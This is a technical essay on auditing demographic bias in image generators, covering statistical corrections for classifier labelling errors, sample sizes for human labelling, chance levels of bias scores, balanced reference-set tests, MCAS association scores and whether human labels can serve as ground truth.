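The labelling errors shrink the difference but can't create or reverse it, as long as a + b is greater than 1. For example, in the researchers' own reassessment of the method with the 2.35% improvement, the uncorrected share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0%, and the corrected share from 73.8% to 69.0%. The improvement was 4.7 points before correction and 4.8 after. Sampling variation could still account for the smallest improvements, but the classifier's average error is not a good reason to dismiss them.

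### Why weak labelling models are hard to correct

The correction divides by a + b − 1, so it also magnifies any error in the measured share. If the labelling model is 95% accurate for both groups, an error of one percentage point becomes 1.1 points after correction. At 65% accuracy it becomes 3.3 points, and at 55% it becomes 10. For CLIP-Uncertain, which recognised only 37% of women, the correction would roughly triple the error.

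When a + b equals 1, the labelling model is as likely to give the label "woman" to a man as to a woman. The measured share is then 1 − b whatever the generator draws, so it cannot be corrected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-chance labels as an assumption of the method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when a + b − 1 is small.

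Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and statisticians still call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In medicine, the two class accuracies are called sensitivity and specificity. Recent work applies the same formula to language models that grade or classify text.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to labels from GPT-5.4, which had judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a check of 164 pairs, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these two accuracies to correct its counts for a set of 65,704 pairs. To calculate an interval, they repeated the correction 10,000 times, varying the accuracies each time because 70 and 94 pairs give only rough estimates of them.

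CLEAM leaves this step out and treats the class accuracies as exactly known, so its 95% intervals are too narrow. Teo and colleagues report 16 average intervals for the gender and hair colour of the StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin faces. About 15 should contain the share found by human labelling, but only 11 do.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes both sources of uncertainty. For n automatically labelled images and a separate set in which people identified n_w women and n_m men, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

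[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + p²·a(1 − a)/n_w + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/n_m] / (a + b − 1)²

Generating more images reduces only the first term. The other two depend on how many images people label.

### How many images people need to label

The usual formula for a proportion gives the number of labelled images needed from each group. To fix a class accuracy of 95% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

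1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 203 images

That is about 200 women and 200 men to measure the accuracy for each group. A less accurate model needs a larger check, with 385 images per group at 90% accuracy and 683 at 80%. Measuring an accuracy of 95% to within 1 point takes about 1,825 images per group. A sample of 50 images with 12 women would measure an accuracy of 95% for women only to within about 12 points.

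With 200 reference images per group and a labelling model that is 95% accurate for both groups, uncertainty about the class accuracies makes the corrected share for a balanced set uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way, or about 0.05 on the signed score. A corrected score of 0.04 would therefore not show that a generator favours men, however many images it produced.

If only 10% of images show women, the accuracy for women has little effect on the corrected share. With both class accuracies at 95%, an error of 3 points in the accuracy for women would change the corrected share by 0.3 points. The same error in the accuracy for men would change it by 3 points, because there are nine times as many men to mislabel. An auditor may therefore not need to find as many as 200 women, which would take about 2,000 random images.

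The best way to divide the labelling between men and women depends on how accurately the model recognises each group. According to the variance formula, if the model is equally accurate for both, people should label men and women in the proportions in which they appear. If it is worse at recognising women, women should make up a larger share of the labelled images. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each group and using the error rates on those to decide how to divide the rest.

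### Correcting with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, does without class accuracies. People label a random sample of the images in the audit, and the auditor subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its count for the full set:

corrected share = model's share in the full set − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 27.5% of 10,000 images as showing women. In a random sample of 400, it labels 112 images (28.0%) as showing women, and people label 122 (30.5%). The model undercounts women by 2.5 points in the sample, so adding 2.5 points gives a corrected share of 30.0% for the full set.

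The same method works for ratings. For example, a vision-language model might give 5,000 images an average stereotype rating of 3.2. If its ratings on a random sample of those images average 3.0 and people's average 2.5, the model rates about 0.5 too high, so the corrected average is 2.7. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't correct ratings directly because it needs separate categories.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two methods and proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. They also analysed a tuned version, in which a factor λ controls how much weight the model's labels get:

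corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the full set − model's share in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone.

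The next table applies the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to an audit of 10,000 images, of which 30% show women. People label 400 of the images, chosen at random. Without any model, those labels would estimate the share of women to within 4.5 percentage points.

| Class accuracy for both groups | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±2.6 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.2 points |
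| 80% | ±6.7 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| 65% | ±15.9 points | ±5.7 points | ±4.3 points |
| 55% | ±49.7 points | ±6.4 points | ±4.5 points |

An auditor who combines 400 human labels with a labelling model that is 95% accurate gets as much information as about 1,600 human labels would give alone. With a model that is 80% accurate, the equivalent is only about 580. Using the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the less accurate model would give a worse estimate than ignoring the model and counting the women in the human-labelled sample.

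*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such a sample. The auditor should also decide in advance how to choose the images. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on the method assumes that earlier labels don't influence which items people label next, although newer versions relax this assumption.

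Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator, because prediction-powered inference can be wrong when the labelled images differ from those in the audit. For example, if half the images in a labelled set show women, the model that recognises 80% of women and 95% of men classifies 42.5% of the images as women, an undercount of 7.5 points. In an audit where 30% of the images show women, it classifies 27.5% as women, an undercount of only 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would add 7.5 points to the audit figure and give 35%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 30%, because it uses the two class accuracies, which are the same in both sets.

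The two results are compatible. Prediction-powered inference is more precise when the auditor has a random sample from the audited images. An auditor who has only a separate reference set, particularly one with different group proportions, needs the Rogan–Gladen estimator and has to assume that the class accuracies are the same in both sets.

### What the corrections cannot repair

Both methods work best on shares computed from many images. The average absolute score in Lyu and colleagues' comparison uses at most 20 images per prompt, and with so few, the correction can produce impossible results. If the model with accuracies of 80% and 95% labels none of 20 images as women, the corrected share is −7%, and if it labels 17 as women, the corrected share is 107%. Auditors can cut such values off at 0% and 100%, but that introduces a bias. Taking absolute values introduces another, because random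 errors in either direction raise the score of a balanced prompt. Correcting this kind of score reliably takes many more images per prompt.

A correction also can't recover a group that the labelling model never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects but an automated judge found none, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate was zero or less. An auditor would face the same problem with a prompt for which the model labelled every person as a man. Having people label a random sample of the images could at least reveal the women the model missed, if they are common enough to appear in it.

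Unclear images need separate treatment, because a model's accuracy on men and women doesn't show how it labels a person seen from behind. In the example with 60 men, 20 women and 20 unclear images, the model labels every clear image correctly but counts 30% women overall. The correction leaves that figure unchanged, although women make up 25% of the clear images. Teo and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the unclear images, which made up only 3% of those from the two face generators and 1% of those from Stable Diffusion. Removing them would be harder to justify for SDXL, where 18% of the images were unclear.

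One solution is to treat "unclear" as a third group. Teo and colleagues describe a version of their correction for more than two groups. It uses a table of how often the model gives each label to each group, and solves one equation per group. It would also work for race, but it needs reference images from every group. At 200 per group, five groups would need 1,000 images.

Some auditors have no human labels for estimating error rates. In health care, researchers often have to guess patients' race from their surname and address to check whether an algorithm treats groups differently. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) proposes assuming a plausible range of errors in these guesses and reporting the lowest and highest disparity that result. An image audit could do the same. If a model labels 27.5% of the people in the images as women, and its accuracy is between 75%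 and 95% for women and between 93% and 99% for men, the correct share lies between 23% and 36%, a wide range that would still rule out equal shares.

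## The view that a metric must first report no bias on balanced images

A bias score of zero is supposed to mean that the images are unbiased, so a metric should score close to zero on images that people have found to be balanced. If it gives those images 0.15 instead, an auditor who gets 0.20 for a generator can't tell how much of that comes from the generator. On this view, auditors should run the metric on a balanced reference set before they report any bias, even if the metric's labels agree closely with human labels.

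Teo and Cheung (2021) pointed out in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* that classifier errors can push the score of a perfectly fair face generator above zero, and that nobody had investigated the effect.

### Tests on images in known proportions

An auditor can't simply make a generator draw men and women in exact proportions, so Teo and Cheung replaced the generator with labelled photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. To imitate a generator that draws 90% men, they would take 90 photographs of men and 10 of women. Any gap between the measured score and the correct one then comes from the classifier.

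Teo and Cheung formed 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups from combinations of four attributes (gender, black hair, smiling and bangs) and compared five ways of measuring the distance from equal shares. They rescaled each measure so that 0 means equal shares and 1 means that every image shows the same group. The rescaled parity gap averaged 0.085 on balanced sets, where it should have been 0. On sets with only one group, where it should have been 1, it was too low by 0.188 on average. They call this a "pinching effect", because a less accurate classifier raises the lowest scores and lowers the highest.

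One of the five measures, specificity, subtracts a weighted average of the smaller shares from the largest share. It had the smallest error on balanced sets (0.028) but the largest on one-group sets (0.234). Balanced images are therefore not enough to test a metric, since a metric that always returned zero would have no error on them.

Teo and colleagues ran a similar test in the supplement to their paper on CLEAM, the correction for class accuracy. They built sets from CelebA photographs that the classifier had not seen, drew 30 batches of 400 images from each set, and averaged the measured shares. The table gives the results for four attributes, along with the classifier's accuracy on the group whose share each row reports and on everyone else.

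| Attribute | Class accuracies | Measured share when correct share is 50% | When it is 70% | When it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.6%, 97.9% | 50.1% | 69.1% | 88.0% |
| Black hair | 88.1%, 88.7% | 50.0% | 65.4% | 80.3% |
| Attractive | 78.0%, 80.7% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| Young | 74.9%, 85.2% | 45.0% | 57.0% | 69.0% |

The black-hair classifier mislabelled more than one image in ten, but it still measured the balanced set at exactly 50% because its errors were about equally common in both directions. On the 90% set, the same errors made the measured imbalance almost ten points too small. For the attribute "young", the balanced set wrongly measured as biased, while a set with a 60/40 split measured 51% and would have looked balanced.

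CLEAM's correction brought the balanced "young" set back to 50.6%. For the balanced gender and black-hair sets, the corrected shares (50.2% and 50.4%) were slightly further from 50% than the uncorrected ones. Teo and colleagues explain that equal error rates make the uncorrected shares look misleadingly accurate only when the set is balanced.

### False alarms and the share at which errors cancel

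For scores that count labels, the measured-share formula from the previous section predicts the result of such a test. For the signed score, with a and b again the class accuracies for women and men, it becomes

measured signed score = (b − a) + (a + b − 1) × correct signed score

On a balanced set the correct score is 0, so the measured score is the difference between the two class accuracies. A labelling model that is 80% accurate for both groups scores 0 and passes, while one that is 99% accurate for men and 90% for women scores 0.09. On an unbalanced set, the measured score also includes the true score multiplied by a + b − 1, where a and b are the accuracies for men and women. Labelling errors therefore shrink the true score's contribution, because this factor is less than 1 unless every label is right.

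Lyu and colleagues did not test their detectors on balanced sets, but the results can be predicted from the accuracies they report for men and women. CLIP recognised about 97.4% of men and 90.0% of women. In a balanced set of 1,000 images, it would label 487 of the 500 men and 50 of the 500 women as men, or 53.7% of the set. CLIP-Uncertain, which recognised 96% of men and 37% of women, would label 79.5% of the same set as men.

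The next table extends the prediction to other proportions and adds MiVOLO (99% and 81%), assuming that the class accuracies stay the same and that any filter removes men and women equally often.

| Men in the set | Correct signed score | CLIP | MiVOLO | CLIP-Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.46 |
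| 10% | −0.80 | −0.63 | −0.46 | 0.33 |

All three detectors come within about 0.05 of the correct score when 90% of the images show men, so an auditor who tested CLIP-Uncertain only on such a set would have little reason to distrust it. But CLIP-Uncertain would also report a majority of men when 90% of the images show women.

The detectors do well on the first row because opposite mistakes nearly cancel there. They cancel exactly when the number of men labelled as women equals the number of women labelled as men. If m is the share of men, this means m × (1 − b) = (1 − m) × (1 − a), and solving for m gives the cancelling share:

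m = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

CLIP's errors cancel when 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.026) = 79.4% of the images show men. For CLIP-Uncertain and MiVOLO, the share is about 94% and 95%. Men made up roughly 81% of the clear images from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 taken together, which is close to CLIP's cancelling share, so CLIP's overall count of men would be off by only about 0.2 percentage points. Men made up about 56% of the clear images from Dreamlike, the third generator, and CLIP would overcount them by about 3 points.

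A metric can therefore match human labels on a skewed generator's output and still fail on balanced images. This is a particular problem when testing bias-reduction methods. If a method changed a generator's output from 79% men to exactly 50%, CLIP would measure the first figure correctly but the second as 53.7%. The researchers would then report a small remaining bias that human labellers would not find.

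### The chance level

Even with perfect labels, a balanced generator rarely gets an average absolute score of zero. If it draws a man or a woman with equal probability each time, the two counts for a single prompt will usually differ, and any difference counts as bias in the absolute score.

With four images, there are 16 equally likely sequences of men and women. Two of them contain only one gender and score 1, eight split three to one and score 0.5, and six split evenly and score 0. The average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 16 = 0.375. For any even number of images n, the same calculation gives

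chance level = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2 / (πn))

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the images. With 20 images per prompt, this is 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176.

| Images per prompt | Chance level of the absolute score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.176 |
| 50 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.080 |
| 400 | 0.040 |

Adding more prompts doesn't lower the chance level, but it makes the average more predictable. A single prompt with 20 images will score 0.5 or more about 4% of the time even if the generator is balanced. Over 100 prompts, a balanced generator's average would usually fall between 0.15 and 0.20. The three generators in Lyu and colleagues' study scored 0.63 to 0.75 on human labels, so chance alone can't explain those scores. But an auditor can't correct them by subtracting the chance level of 0.176, because chance adds much less to the score of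 a heavily skewed prompt, where it rarely reverses the majority.

Lyu and colleagues don't calculate how much heavy filtering could inflate a balanced generator's score, but the table shows it. CLIP-Prob kept three or four clear images per prompt, which would raise the score from 0.176 to between 0.375 and 0.5, even if the filter favoured neither gender and every remaining label was right. Prompts left with only one image would raise it further, since a single image always scores 1.

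The parity gap also has a chance level. For two groups, it is half that of the absolute score. With 20 images per prompt and equal target shares, it is about 0.070 for five groups and 0.051 for ten. The maximum gaps are also smaller with more groups, and chance alone produces about 18% of the maximum with two groups, 22% with five and 29% with ten. An auditor who compared gender bias with skin-tone bias on this relative scale would tend to find more bias in skin tone, even if the generator was balanced on both.

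### A correction from research on model accuracy

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in summary measures of how much a model's performance, such as its accuracy, varies between social groups. They proved that sampling variation inflates several common measures, and showed by simulation that it inflates the rest. For absolute differences, the proof uses Jensen's inequality. The average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so random errors that cancel in a plain average still add to an average of absolute values.

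In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave a model the same true accuracy of 80% for 100 groups of 50 people each, so the true variance between groups was zero. The expected variance of the measured accuracies is still 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. Subtracting the groups' average sampling variance removes this excess.

The same idea works for image audits if the auditor squares the signed scores instead of taking absolute values. For a signed score s from n images, an unbiased estimate of the squared score is

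corrected squared score = (n × s² − 1) / (n − 1)

For the doctor run with 12 men and 6 women, s² is 0.111 and the corrected value is 0.059. An evenly split prompt gets a slightly negative value. The auditor should keep these negative values when averaging over prompts. They offset the positive values from prompts that look skewed by chance, so the expected average for a balanced generator is zero.

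Bootstrapping, a common way to get an interval, makes the problem worse. It recalculates the score on many new samples drawn from the observed data, which adds a second round of random variation to the one already in the data. In Lum and colleagues' two simulations without real differences, bootstrap intervals for both the uncorrected and the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. After a second correction to account for the resampling, over 99% of the intervals contained zero. In an image audit, bootstrapped absolute scores for a balanced generator with 20 images per prompt would average about 0.25, well above the chance level of 0.176.

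### The full test procedure

An auditor can combine known proportions, human labels and the chance level into one test:

1. Fix the target distribution. For equal shares, half of the reference images show women. For a target from workforce data, 87 of every 100 nurses do.
2. Assemble the images so that men and women appear in the same occupations, settings and poses. A female doctor facing the camera in a hospital ward should have a male counterpart.
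3. Have at least two people label each image without seeing the prompt, the intended group or the metric's output. Replace images on which they disagree.
4. Decide how large an error is acceptable and write down the rule for passing.
5. Run the audit's own pipeline with the same filters, cut-offs, formula and number of images per prompt.
6. Compare the result with the chance level.
7. Repeat the test with splits of 70/30 and 90/10, in both directions.

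The match in step 2 has to hold within each occupation. Suppose a labelling model ignores faces and labels every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man. Its labels are all correct on a set of 50 female nurses and 50 male engineers. Half are wrong on a set of 25 men and 25 women from each occupation, but the signed score for the whole set is still 0. The failure shows only in the separate scores for the two occupations, −1 and +1, whose average absolute value is 1 when it should be 0.

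Step 5 covers mistakes that class accuracy does not detect. If a face filter keeps 98% of the images of men but only 90% of the images of women, a balanced set gets a signed score of 0.04 even when every remaining image is labelled correctly. The reference set should also contain unclear images at about the rate the generator produces them. For example, a set might contain 44 images of men, 44 of women and 12 that are unclear. If a model with no "unknown" option labels nine of the unclear images as men and three as women, the score is 0.06. Human labellers would leave those images out and get a score of 0.

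The right chance level for step 6 depends on how the auditor builds the set. If each prompt gets 20 images drawn at random from a balanced pool, the expected average absolute score is 0.176. If each prompt gets exactly ten images of men and ten of women, perfect labels give 0 because the split never varies. Labelling errors still raise the score, even when they favour neither group. On this second kind of set, a labelling model that is 95% accurate for both men and women would give an average score of about 0.07.

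Step 7 needs few extra labels, because the auditor can draw all the splits from one labelled pool. The measured signed score should follow a straight line when plotted against the true score. The balanced set shows how far the measured score is from zero when the true score is zero, and a skewed set shows how much the metric shrinks real differences. The remaining splits test whether the relationship is linear. It may not be if, for instance, the filter treats rare groups differently.

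The choice of rule in step 4 matters because passing any metric whose score is not significantly different from zero would make the check easier to pass with a small reference set. With CLIP's class accuracies, the expected signed score on a balanced set is 0.074. On 20 men and 20 women, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.22, so CLIP would pass. On 200 of each, it would run from 0.03 to 0.12, and CLIP would fail.

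A better rule is that the whole interval must lie within a margin chosen in advance, such as ±0.10. CLIP fails this rule on both of those sets, because neither is large enough to exclude an error above 0.10. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.10, just inside the margin, which would show that the error is real but small enough to pass. The margin should be well below the smallest bias that the auditor plans to report.

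### Where the images can come from

An auditor can have people label the generator's own images and then keep equal numbers of men and women for each prompt. If a prompt produces only one gender, the auditor can generate images of the other by naming it in the prompt, as long as people check the results.

*Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* describes image sets of this kind, with prompts such as "an image of a Black female chief executive officer". In the hand-labelled sample, CLIP recognised 95% of 549 men, and about 99% of the images it labelled as men showed men. Most of its errors were men labelled as women, the opposite of the pattern in Lyu and colleagues' images. On a balanced version of this set, CLIP would probably have undercounted men slightly.

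Real photographs avoid the problem of generators ignoring part of a prompt. Sony AI's FHIBE dataset is a possible source because the people in its photographs reported their own attributes. For most audits, other people would still need to label the photographs, since bias scores usually concern how a person looks to a viewer, which can differ from what the person reports. Photographs also lack the distorted faces and hands that make some generated images hard to label.

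An image set balanced by a classifier is a poor choice for this test. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing images to their source, used FairFace to pick real portraits with an even mix of genders and races. This may suit the benchmark's purpose, but such a set can't test FairFace or a model that makes similar mistakes.

If a classifier recognises 99% of men and 90% of women, then in a pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women it will label 1,090 people as men, 100 of them wrongly, and 910 as women, 10 of them wrongly. If a researcher picks 500 at random from each labelled group, human labellers will find that about 46% are men. The classifier will report exactly 50% because its own labels determined the selection. It therefore passes the test, while an accurate classifier would report about 46% and fail.

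### Sets that are balanced in gender but not in everything else

Critics can object that no set of images is balanced in every respect. Men and women in photographs tend to appear with different objects and in different places, so a metric might respond to a tennis racket or a kitchen instead of the person. These differences might then produce a non-zero score on a gender-balanced set, or contribute to a score of zero.

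The best evidence for this comes from Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They studied bias tests for vision-language models, not image generators, using four collections of photographs with gender labels. They sampled equal numbers of men and women, then trained classifiers to predict gender from features other than the person's appearance. Classifiers given a list of the objects in the picture were 71% to 81% accurate, depending on the collection, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the person blacked out, the background gave 58% to 66%. An 8 × 8 pixel version that kept little more than colour gave 56% to 68%. Lighting gave close to 50% in three of the four collections.

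Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs slightly and measured the bias scores again. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurred the background. A human study confirmed that people could still recognise the gender of the person shown. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference between photographs of men and photographs of women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?". For CLIP and similar models, it was the gender imbalance among the images that best matched a neutral prompt.

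Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the scores of LLaVA-OneVision, a question-answering model, by an average of 20.1% and those of one version of CLIP by 16.6%. Among the mildest alterations, blurring the background caused the largest changes, 175% for question-answering models and 43% for CLIP-type models. The same mild blur on the same photographs changed the score of another model, Qwen2-VL, by only 9%. Changes in brightness usually had little effect. Some rankings also changed, with Qwen2-VL going from the least biased model on one collection to the second most biased after the researchers blacked out objects.

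The percentages may make the problem look larger than it is, because they are relative to the original score. A change from 0.010 to 0.0275, for example, is a 175% change. Hirota and colleagues left out cases with an original score below 0.005, but small changes to scores just above that limit can still produce large percentages. The altered rankings are more worrying, because people use such benchmarks to choose between models.

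For image generators, the objection is weaker against scores that count labels, because people can judge whether a picture appears to show a man or a woman. If a labelling model relies on aprons and toolboxes, its mistakes will show up on men with aprons and women with toolboxes, as long as the reference set includes them. The objection justifies matching the images carefully, but it doesn't justify accepting a metric that gives the wrong count.

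The objection is stronger against scores that compare embeddings or have a model rate stereotypes, because no correct label exists for a single image. If the women in a reference set stand in kitchens more often than the men, an auditor can't tell whether a non-zero score reflects gender or the kitchens. Hirota and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove all such differences, since many are hard to annotate and artificial replacement images carry the biases of the generators that make them. Removing too much can also discard informative features. They recommend reporting each bias score with its sensitivity to small alterations.

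An auditor can apply this advice to the balanced set by blurring the backgrounds, blacking out some objects and running the metric again. If the score moves from 0.02 to 0.15, the metric's original pass depended on the surroundings.

### Association scores and permutation tests

The Multimodal Composite Association Score (MCAS) shows how hard it can be to locate zero on a scale without labels. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Multimodal Composite Association Score*, introduced it to measure gender associations in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. For each generator they produced 128 anchor images from prompts for men and women, and 560 target images of occupations, sports, objects and scenes. They used CLIP to turn images and text into embeddings. As in *T2IAT*, a target's association is positive if it is more similar to the male anchors than to the female ones. MCAS adds up four such associations:

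| Component | Gender represented by | Target represented by |
|---|---|---|
| Image–image | Anchor images | Generated images |
| Image–text prompt | Anchor images | The prompt |
| Image–text attributes | Words such as "he" and "she" | Generated images |
| Text–text | Words such as "he" and "she" | The prompt |

Mandal and colleagues read a total of zero as neutral. *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) goes further, stating that all the association scores of a completely unbiased model will be zero. But two of the four components don't use the target images. If CLIP associates the words "chief executive officer" with men, the text–text score stays positive even when the generator draws equal numbers of male and female executives. A balanced set of images can therefore test only the image–image and image–text attributes scores, and the full MCAS could fail the test because of CLIP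 alone.

Even the image–image score may not be zero for a balanced set. Suppose images of male doctors have an average similarity of 0.80 to the male anchors and 0.76 to the female ones, while images of female doctors have 0.74 and 0.82. The associations are 0.04 and −0.08, so a set with equal numbers of male and female doctors would score −0.02. This could happen if the generator draws women more uniformly than men. In *Generated Bias*, MCAS ranges only from −0.14 to 0.12, and several targets, including swimming and badminton, score between −0.02 and 0.02.

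A shifted zero could also affect the 2023 conclusion that gender associations tend to be stronger when they involve women. In the DALL-E 2 results from 2024, objects stereotypically linked to men average 0.03 and those linked to women −0.08. If the correct zero for these images were −0.03, the two associations would be about equally strong. Sports show the opposite pattern, so one shift can't explain all the results, but measuring any shift requires balanced images.

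Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) encountered a related problem when they extended the score in *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)*. They found that the anchors they added for non-binary people were skewed towards the female anchors, and introduced an offset to compensate. In both 2024 papers, they took the gender of each anchor image from its prompt and did not have people check it, so images that did not match their prompts could also have moved the zero point.

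A permutation test can show whether an association score is larger than chance would produce. For the image–image score, the auditor first computes the score with the anchors' real gender labels. The auditor then shuffles the labels among the 128 anchor images and recomputes the score, perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of all these scores, including the real one, that are at least as far from zero as the real one. A small p-value means that shuffled labels would rarely produce such a strong association.

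Shuffling single images makes the result look too certain, because Mandal and colleagues generated 16 anchors from each of eight phrases, and images from the same phrase resemble one another. Shuffling whole phrases is safer. If four phrases describe men and four describe women, they can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Adding phrases would help more than adding images per phrase.

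This test also can't separate gender from anything else that distinguishes the anchors. If the men all stand outdoors and the women indoors, a set of landscapes could get a significant male score. A second version avoids this by shuffling the targets. The auditor takes the generator's images of, say, executives and a balanced reference set of executives in similar settings, and measures how strongly each image is associated with the same anchors. The test statistic is the difference between the two sets' average associations. Shuffling the images between the sets shows how large a difference chance would produce.

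Suppose three audited images have associations of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and three reference images have 0.02, 0.00 and −0.02. The averages differ by 0.04. The six images can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only the actual division gives a difference that large in the same direction, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The two-sided p-value is 0.10. With the 20 images per target that Mandal and colleagues generated, the test could detect much smaller differences.

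In this version, the balanced images provide the zero point, so it no longer matters whether their average is 0 or −0.02. But it becomes more important that the two sets match, because if the reference images are photographs and the audited ones look like illustrations, the difference in style alone can produce a small p-value.

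## The view that human labels cannot serve as the truth

The tests and corrections described so far treat human labels as correct. Critics object that such checks only compare one labeller with another. A real person in a photograph has a gender identity and an ancestry, and can tell a researcher about them. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argue in *Stable Bias* that generated figures, by contrast, have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only visual features that viewers interpret as signs of them.

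If human labels cannot serve as the truth, correcting a bias score for class accuracy replaces the model's labels with the perceptions of whoever labelled the reference images, without bringing the score closer to the truth.

### What a label measures

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, an abstract idea such as socioeconomic status, from its operationalization, the procedure that produces a number for it. They start with height, where each measurement is the true value plus an error:

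measurement = true height + error

The average of many measurements of a person's height approaches the true height if the errors don't favour one direction. For a photographed person's gender, a self-report like those in FHIBE can provide the true value, so researchers can work out how often viewers are wrong. A generated person has no true gender to check the labels against. Adding labellers still makes the average more stable, but it approaches the share of viewers who would choose a given label.

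Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures what it is said to measure. One of the seven aspects that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct. They warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. It counts arrests as crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, and the agreement would hide the shared mistake. Likewise, a labelling model and the people who check it might both label someone a woman because of an apron.

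Another aspect is content validity, which is whether the number covers the whole concept. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a 2025 labelling of people in a large collection of web images, covers only perceived men and women. One reason it gives is that visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising non-binary people. With labels like these, a generator could get a perfect gender score without depicting anyone as non-binary.

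Some audits accept this objection but still use human labels. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* used the majority label from three annotators, who labelled the gender and race of people in videos and could choose "Other" or "Can't answer". The researchers call it "inherently impossible" to assess identity from appearance alone, and present the labels as perceived categories.

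### How the available answers change the count

The answers a labeller can choose from can change a bias score even when the images stay the same. In a test for *Strike a POSE* (2026), the vision-language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 described 800 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, with the option to label a person's gender as unclear. It never chose the opposite of the gender in the prompt, but it labelled gender as unclear for about 13% of the women, compared with 1% of the men.

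At those rates, a set of 100 requested men and 100 requested women would give 99 clear men and 87 clear women, a signed score of 0.06. A model that had to label everyone "man" or "woman" would give a score of 0 if every label matched the prompt and 0.13 if it labelled all the unclear people as men.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a labeller finds two answers reasonable but can give only one. People and models may settle such cases differently. Suppose that, for 30 of 100 faces, both the people and the model would accept either White or Hispanic as the label. Forced to choose, people label 24 of them White and 6 Hispanic, while the model does the reverse. The model's Hispanic share is then 18 percentage points higher, even though the people and the model agree on which labels are reasonable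 for each face. Letting them select every reasonable answer would remove the difference.

Allowing for several reasonable answers can also change which labelling model a researcher chooses. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The model with the highest agreement under a common method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

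### A model that saw more Hispanic faces than people did

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of three generators with US census data. Each of the 150 prompts named an occupation, a place or a surname, and each generator produced 100 images per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, labelled each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

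Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 images. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between them and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category alone, a version of kappa for several labellers was only 0.463. The other label was White in 59% of the disagreements about that category and Asian in 33%. Gemini labelled more images as Hispanic than either person did, often for faces that the researchers saw as White.

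If this were corrected as a labelling error, the corrected share would depend on whose labels were used, because the two researchers also disagreed considerably with each other about who looked Hispanic. Mucher and colleagues write that race has "no possible ground truth", especially in generated images.

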